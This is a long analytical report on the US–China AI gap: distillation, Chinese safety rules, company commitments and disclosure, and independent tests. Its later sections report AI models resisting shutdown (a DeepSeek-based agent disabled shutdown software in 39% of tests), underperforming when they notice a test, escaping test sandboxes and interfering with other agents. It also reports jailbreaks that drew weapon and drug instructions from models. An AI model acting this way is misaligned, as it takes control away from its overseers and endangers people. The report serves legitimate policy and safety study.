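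Both figures come from the companies, and neither measures the effect on Chinese models. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the safeguards, and ChinaTalk describes some that already exist. A grey market of resellers offers Claude through foreign proxies, and some resellers sell their users' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions.

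Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It works well for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. But a coding agent edits files and runs tests, often on the customer's own computer, and the customer can see every step. A distiller can learn from those steps without the reasoning. ChinaTalk thinks agentic coding is the skill that Chinese companies have copied most and where they are closest to the United States. It is also the most useful skill for automating AI research and building cyberattacks.

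### How much of the gap does distillation close?

The best-known estimate comes from IFP, the think tank behind the 16-to-1 compute ratio. According to ChinaTalk, IFP used past growth in capabilities to estimate that 16 times the compute should give American companies a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese companies shorten this lead by about 6.5 months through distillation, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model.

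80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figure follows if capability rises by the same amount each time compute doubles:

- A factor of 16 is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16).
- If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months.
- Distillation's 6.5 months then equal 6.5 ÷ 3.25 = 2 doublings, or four times the compute.

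As a formula, the expected lead in months is 3.25 × log₂(R), where R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If R is 7, which is the ratio of the two countries' shares of compute in Epoch AI's data, the formula gives a lead of only about nine months. With an actual lag of seven months, distillation and everything else need to explain only two. The ratio of 16, which gives a lead of 13 months, is probably closer to the truth for the leading companies. But if the real lag is nine months, because American companies hold finished models back, only four of those 13 months need explaining, which is equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute.

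It is also uncertain how many months of lead a doubling of compute provides. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about eight months rather than 13, and the present gap would be close to what one would expect. One commenter objected that the estimate relies on a few American models that used large amounts of compute inefficiently, so later models could easily match them with less. Distillation may also account for some of the fall, since training on a stronger model's outputs is one way to match it with less compute.

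Political and technical observers also disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on American models. In a joint congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, the researcher Beren (2026) agrees that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can give a new model a quick start at reasoning when those outputs come from frontier models, especially early in training. But he thinks distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and doubts that cutting it off would slow Chinese companies substantially.

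It is also unclear whether distilled models fall short of the originals. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that they match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and pointed to the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the distillation allegations. This could make sense if American safeguards keep distillers from collecting many examples of attacks. But the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI reports on cyber tasks is no longer than the general lag, which counts against that explanation.

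IFP's estimate is plausible, but distillation could be shortening the lag by anything from a month or two to more than half a year. If IFP is right and the autumn defences work, the lag should grow towards a year. But the American rule on rented chips took effect at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown.

### Other ways to follow, and Chinese innovation

Companies behind the frontier save money even if they never copy a frontier model's outputs. Frontier companies pay high prices for new training datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. The House report says American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

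This material is becoming more important. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage that uses most of it, will take up about 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

Followers also learn from the leaders which methods work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several other companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners knew was possible once one had run it. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI doubts that followers gain enough this way to make up for having less compute.

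Theft could close the gap faster than any of these, because a stolen copy of a model's weights would cut the lag behind that model to almost nothing. ChinaTalk lists stolen weights and secrets among the possible channels but doesn't estimate how much Chinese companies have gained from them.

Chinese companies also have ideas of their own. DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's gains to growing expertise and better use of Chinese hardware.

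This talent probably doesn't explain why the gap is so small, because American companies have plenty of it too. Qian notes that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Innovation keeps Chinese companies competent, but companies with more compute can run more experiments and can also adopt the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish.

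### What this means for lead and containment

A company that holds back a dangerous model can expect others to match it within about half a year to a year. The backward-looking lag of four to eight months is a cautious planning figure. The most capable models may take somewhat longer to match, judging by the forward-looking gap. This leaves enough time to fix many software flaws, but the gap in cyberattack capability has narrowed since 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

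Anthropic argues in its policy paper that the United States may be able to lock in a longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, if it closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation. The paper cites a study that found tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the IFP conversion, a ratio of 11 corresponds to a lead of about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require a ratio of roughly 170. A 24-month lead therefore seems out of reach unless something else widens the gap, such as AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic expects.

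The American lead also depends on how well developers keep others from copying their models' capabilities. They can reduce distillation by limiting who gets access to their models, but they lose customers by doing so. Distillers shut out by one company can also move to another with a similar model, so Anthropic's defences will do little for the American lead if its competitors' defences are weak.

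## Which safety rules does the Chinese state impose on developers?

A Chinese company needs the state's approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China. To get it, the company mainly has to show that the chatbot will not produce politically or socially harmful content. Since 2024, Chinese officials and standards bodies have also written about AI-assisted weapons and about AI that escapes human control. They have done so almost entirely in guidance, policy papers and drafts, which developers have no legal duty to follow.

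| Rule | Date | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Harmful content, above all political |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Binding on government bodies | Disasters, including AI incidents |
| Basic security requirements (GB/T 45654) | April 2025 | Voluntary on paper, but the yardstick for approval | Harmful content |
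| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Binding | Fakes |
| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Voluntary | Security incidents |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding, but adds no duties | Risk monitoring |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy that prepares later rules | Agents that misbehave |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary | All risks, including loss of control |
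| Agent-safety standard | In preparation since mid-2026 | Draft (mandatory once issued) | Agents that misbehave |
| Export controls on AI | October 2026 | Draft, with binding registration in the meantime | Cyberattack tools, leading models |

### What a developer must do before and after a launch

The main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers must register the model and pass a security assessment before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

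The developer tests the model first. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 kinds of risk to test for, in five groups: prohibited content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers. The standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024, which describes the test. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another set it should answer. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive topic.

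The developer then submits its results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks before the CAC decides. The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended, though a developer that wants approval has little choice but to meet it.

After launch, the developer must label what the model generates. Since September 2025, this has required both a visible label and one in the file's metadata. If the model produces illegal content, the Interim Measures require the developer to stop that output, correct the model and report to the authorities. General rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious attack or data leak.

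The political duties are the most demanding. Models must uphold "core socialist values", so they may not call for overthrowing the government or splitting the country. Other duties protect users from discrimination, privacy violations and fake content. The rules cover physical harm only marginally. For example, a question about building a bomb would probably count as terrorism or violence, so an approved chatbot should refuse it.

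A refusal test measures how a model responds to the test questions, not how much it could help an attacker who gets round its refusals or removes them from an open-weight copy. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in China. OpenAI's framework can require safeguards while a model is still in development, but a Chinese model that escaped from its developer's test environment during development would not yet have gone through the approval process.

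### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework gives severe risks much more attention. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance, has released a new version every September since 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, these updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

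The first version already said that nobody could rule out a loss of control in which a future AI obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Zhang and colleagues note that both versions also cover the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards that shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

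By September 2026, some of these dangers were no longer hypothetical. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- A model that users told to shut down disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
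- A model that noticed it was in a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what it had done.
- A model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score.

The last of these resembles what happened in July 2026, when agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

Version 3.0 also warns that agents may start cyberattacks on their own in pursuit of a legitimate goal. Its preface calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. Its list of severe risks looks much like those in Western safety frameworks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, finds that the document covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, along with Chinese concerns such as threats to ideological security. TC260 also counts other countries' export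 controls as an AI safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

The proposed remedies are most concrete for agents. According to OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. TC260 also grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The intelligence criterion is the closest the framework comes to a dangerous-capability threshold. But a high grade creates no legal duty, and the research firm SemiAnalysis, in a report covered by The Indian Express, found that version 3.0 imposes no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do.

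### Emergency plans and rules for agents

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The entry may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a short entry on a list could equally refer to hacked AI systems.

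TC260 followed in September 2025 with voluntary guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten types, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommend automated monitoring of models' inputs and outputs. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly, and the AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new legal requirements.

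China has moved faster on agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. AI Safety in China credits OpenClaw, an agent system, with making agent safety a national concern. In May 2026, the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to CNA, the policy tells developers to better detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final decision.

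The policy seems to be mainly a plan for later rules, although CNA calls its provisions requirements. According to an unofficial translation, *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), the policy supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public safety, but only encourages companies to follow the relevant standards in their products.

By July 2026, Chinese authorities had approved a project to write a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told CNA that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. MLex says it would extend Chinese regulation from content and training data to systems that act on their own.

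It is less clear whether the standard will deal with the most severe risks. An earlier TC260 report on agents proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, that report focuses on everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also suggests limits on agents' autonomy.

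### The draft export ban

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

China's proposed export bans would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, Ding and Anderson report. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave the example of technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself, and warned that non-state groups could get hold of it (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and exports of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure,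 according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

The licensing rule covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. By ChinaTalk's reading, meeting any one of three thresholds is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train the model. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that.
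- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- The model ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a rule that applies only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability.

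The ban on attack tools is the closest China has come to a rule triggered by a dangerous capability. The licensing thresholds depend instead on size and rank, so a model could need a licence because it scored among the ten best for safety. ChinaTalk counts the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

Both parts of the draft concern transfers abroad, so they would not stop a company from building an attack tool or require it to test for one. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports involving open-source development could get automatic licences. It is unclear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose open-weight model that is good at cyberattacks. Several companies have reduced their new models' offensive skills since the proposal, apparently as a precaution.

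In mid-November, Ding and Anderson still described the ban as a proposal, but one part already has legal force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list with such an interim system, and thinks Beijing wants the data before deciding what to license.

### What is known about enforcement

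The state controls product launches in practice. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, and released several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to CNA. The CAC also acts against products already on the market. In June 2025, it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed some 960,000 items of illegal content in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse.

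The Chinese state can also exert control over companies that have moved abroad. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had relocated to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, a security review led by China's economic planning agency then forced the two companies to undo the deal.

None of these cases was about weapons or loss of control, though state-linked researchers do test for some severe risks. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high-risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the tests, mention no legal consequences for the developers.

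Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China still urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). In the same report, a researcher at a state institute described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Without regular outside tests of guardrails, this system probably has to rely heavily on the companies' own assessments.

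### Firmer rules for different dangers

Chinese rules are more durable than Western companies' own frameworks, at least against commercial pressure. A Chinese company cannot launch without approval, and it cannot rewrite the Interim Measures the way a Western company can rewrite its own framework. But the state also has aims that compete with safety, and TC260's framework names promoting AI innovation as its first priority.

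Critics reply that the binding rules address the wrong dangers. No rule requires a developer to test whether its model can help build a biological weapon, or to withhold the model if it can. SemiAnalysis concludes that the rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A recent ban on AI partners for minors fits this description. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that the regulations primarily target content and security problems, not catastrophes.

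The state security minister's priorities are similar. In September 2026, he listed six risks from AI, with threats to political security first and cyberattacks second (etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026)). The list does not include biological weapons or loss of control.

For catastrophic risks, the critics have the stronger case. The contrast between Chinese law and Western promises is also out of date, because California's Senate Bill 53 holds large frontier developers to their published frameworks. It also requires them to describe how they test for weapons assistance, cyberattack skills and evasion of human control, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law leaves many decisions to the companies, but it deals directly with dangerous capabilities.

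China could close this gap quickly if it wanted to. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt frontier safety frameworks. They argue that such frameworks fit the prevention and monitoring stages of the country's emergency system, and that GB/T 45654 already shows regulators are willing to set numerical pass marks for models. The planner said in early November it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. The agent standard is probably the first chance to put a capability threshold in a binding rule, but TC260's work so far suggests the standard will focus on permissions, monitoring and human approval.

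## What do Chinese companies promise and disclose about safety?

Most of China's leading AI companies have signed safety commitments that resemble the Seoul commitments but leave out the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds. No major Chinese developer is known to have published a frontier safety framework, and few publish the results of safety tests. They may still test a good deal in private, where outsiders can't check, so the public record may understate their safety work.

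### The commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised the commitments with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry. Singer argues that this backing gives the promises extra weight, since industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities.

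The original text had six commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the first five as safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and model transparency, and the sixth was to advance research on frontier safety. Compared with the Seoul commitments, they look like this:

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Teams or structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
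| Testing, including simulated attacks on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can and cannot do | Yes | Yes |
| Safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Use of AI for global challenges | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Yes, in more detail | Yes, in less detail |
| Precautions for open-source models | Yes | No specific promise |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | No | Yes |
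| Planned steps if a model reaches a threshold | No | Yes |
| Promise not to develop or deploy if the risk stays too high | No | Yes |

The last three rows are the core of the Seoul commitments. Without them, a Chinese company could test a model, find that it gives serious help with biological weapons, and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments. The added promise to take precautions with open-source models matters because many Chinese companies release their weights, but it doesn't specify when to withhold a model.

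Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies hurt the economy.

CAICT published a revised version in July 2025. The sixth commitment now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people could abuse AI in high-risk settings. But the revision doesn't define these risks, and it drops the original's references to agents and robots. A new seventh commitment covers international exchanges on safety. Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin joined the signatories. They mostly make phones, network equipment or security software, so they add little coverage of frontier models.

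It is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by the commitments. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says DeepSeek was absent from the second round. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how signatories carry out their commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to reveal much about any one company.

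The commitments could still lead to firmer rules. Singer notes that the same industry alliance drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the pledge became a foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Have the Chinese signatories of Seoul published frameworks?

By the end of 2025, METR had found no framework from the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, still found none from Z.ai. It also found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, neither of which had signed in Seoul.

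Z.ai pointed out in its prospectus for investors that it was the only Chinese AI company to sign the commitments at the summit, according to Inferential Gap's *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026). But the blog cites an accountability tracker that had found no evidence by the February 2025 deadline that Z.ai had acted on any of the commitments' five main areas. Later that year, Z.ai indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

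On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a staged release of GLM-5.3 because attackers might misuse the model's skill at finding software flaws. Z.ai first offered the model through its own coding products, where a classifier and a monitor of the model's reasoning look for harmful cyber activity. It planned to have selected security partners test the model next, then open it to outside developers, and finally release the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations.

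Inferential Gap believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. The blog would have preferred no fixed date, because Z.ai indicated that it would release the weights two weeks after launch even if the evaluations needed longer. Z.ai also started a service that scans open-source projects for flaws. A month earlier, its co-founder Tang Jie had told staff that the company planned to commit about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) to mechanistic interpretability, research into how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

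These steps are better evidence of concern than a signature, because they took Z.ai time and may have cost it money. But without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can predict which future model it would delay, or for how long.

### A framework from Shanghai, and a Chinese safety institute

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a detailed frontier safety framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. None of the large Chinese AI companies wrote it. The framework covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models, reducing risks and assigning responsibility.

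The framework uses two kinds of threshold. Red lines mark dangers that a developer must not allow, and early warning indicators show that a model is getting close to one. The thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. This list is longer than those in most Western companies' frameworks.

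The laboratory and Concordia AI also tested 18 leading models against these thresholds. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the laboratory's work as moving closer to British and American evaluations. The framework shows that Chinese researchers know how to write and apply capability thresholds, but companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek have no obligation to follow it.

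The laboratory and CAICT belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it mainly represents China in international discussions. It is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and its prominent figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

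CnAISDA did not test models itself in 2025, although several of its members did. It also had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers. An official from China's state economic planner has confirmed that the government supports it. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could cause catastrophes, but the association appears to have no power to impose them on companies.

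### How often do companies publish safety results?

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), 741 of the models were for products and 116 for research.

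SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. It counted a result only if it gave a number or substantive finding about that particular model, on a subject such as harmful outputs, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It did not count general statements that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe.

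| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 models with results, 22 were released to the public before their results were published. The remaining 13 of the 857 releases presumably came with some disclosure that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a particular model.

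The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look more secretive about their main models than they are. SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results for its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would score 10%, even if the smaller ones posed little danger. Companies also differ in how they name and divide their releases, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them on safety. The review starts in 2021, two years before the first frontier safety frameworks, when publishing such results was less common everywhere.

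SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its figure for Chinese companies can't show how much less they disclose. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches. Nobody knows what share of all their releases, counted the same way and including minor ones, comes with a report.

In the same review, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Western safety frameworks depend on such tests. This finding is more useful than the previous one because it doesn't depend on how one counts minor versions.

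### How do Chinese and Western companies compare?

The broadest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to respond.

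| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28)* | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
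| Z.ai (China) | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

\* The index's text gives OpenAI a C+.

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, but every Chinese company scored well below the top three, which are all American-owned. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem.

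The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws, and all three received an F. They did better on current harms, which covers safety benchmark scores, privacy and responses to incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta, xAI and Mistral in this area. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and credited it with disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave more openly than its peers did.

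The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Z.ai and DeepSeek overall grades of D. Its reviewers praised practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The institute also said that Chinese rules and technical standards gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. In the next edition, Z.ai's grade fell to D− and DeepSeek's to F. By 2026, the institute was recommending that Chinese companies do more than defer to regulators, an approach it called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

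The grades have the same weakness as the SemiAnalysis count. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices. It also relied on companies' official reports, which it couldn't verify, so a company that describes its testing well may get a better grade than one that tests just as much in private.

### What happens when outsiders test the models?

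Outside tests don't depend on what a company chooses to publish. Most of those run on Chinese models measure how easily someone can bypass a model's safeguards.

China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes an informal test in which researchers used simple jailbreaks in English to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax from both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. People had used the same trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the prompts.

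The test used few prompts and gave no success rate, so it shows that the safeguards failed but not how often. According to China Media Project, DeepSeek's own technical papers report that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek says a separate risk-control system solves the problem, but the researchers had tested the model on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

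Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania also tested DeepSeek-R1 and reported that every attack with a harmful prompt succeeded. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has replaced it several times since.

Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the coding models evaluated by a major state-affiliated think tank lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. CAICT has tested models' safety since 2024 and expanded its benchmark in February 2026 to give much more attention to frontier risks, *AI Safety in China* reported. The newsletter *ChinAI* compared three Chinese safety evaluations and found that CAICT's stood out for its regular updates.

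Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, did name the model it tested. In October 2026, it ran 34 evaluations of agents built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, using public access and no money from DeepSeek. These mainly tested whether an agent would stay under human control. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports the results:

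- The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.
- When warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.
- During one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

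The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a test, so it may behave differently in normal use. The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that a clear instruction prevents most of this behaviour, at least in the tests. If a developer doesn't know to give that instruction, the model will be less obedient.

Chinese models have also caused concern outside planned evaluations. According to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a cybersecurity test environment developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The article mentions similar incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot also reviewed its models after they produced harmful outputs.

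Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks such risks over time. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026 but safety against loss of control had stagnated, and by August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

### Do the companies test in private?

DeepSeek says in a public document about its models and training that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and is developing internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab48. It gives no result that an outsider could link to a particular model, so the statement would not count in the SemiAnalysis review. Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the review measured disclosure and that companies may have tested their models internally.

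This defence is convincing for some kinds of testing. A company must pass the state's content tests before it can offer a public chatbot in China, and it submits the results to the regulator rather than publishing them. Chinese companies with approved chatbots must therefore have run many more safety tests than the 31 published results suggest. DeepSeek's jailbreak figures also show that it has compared its models' safeguards with competitors'.

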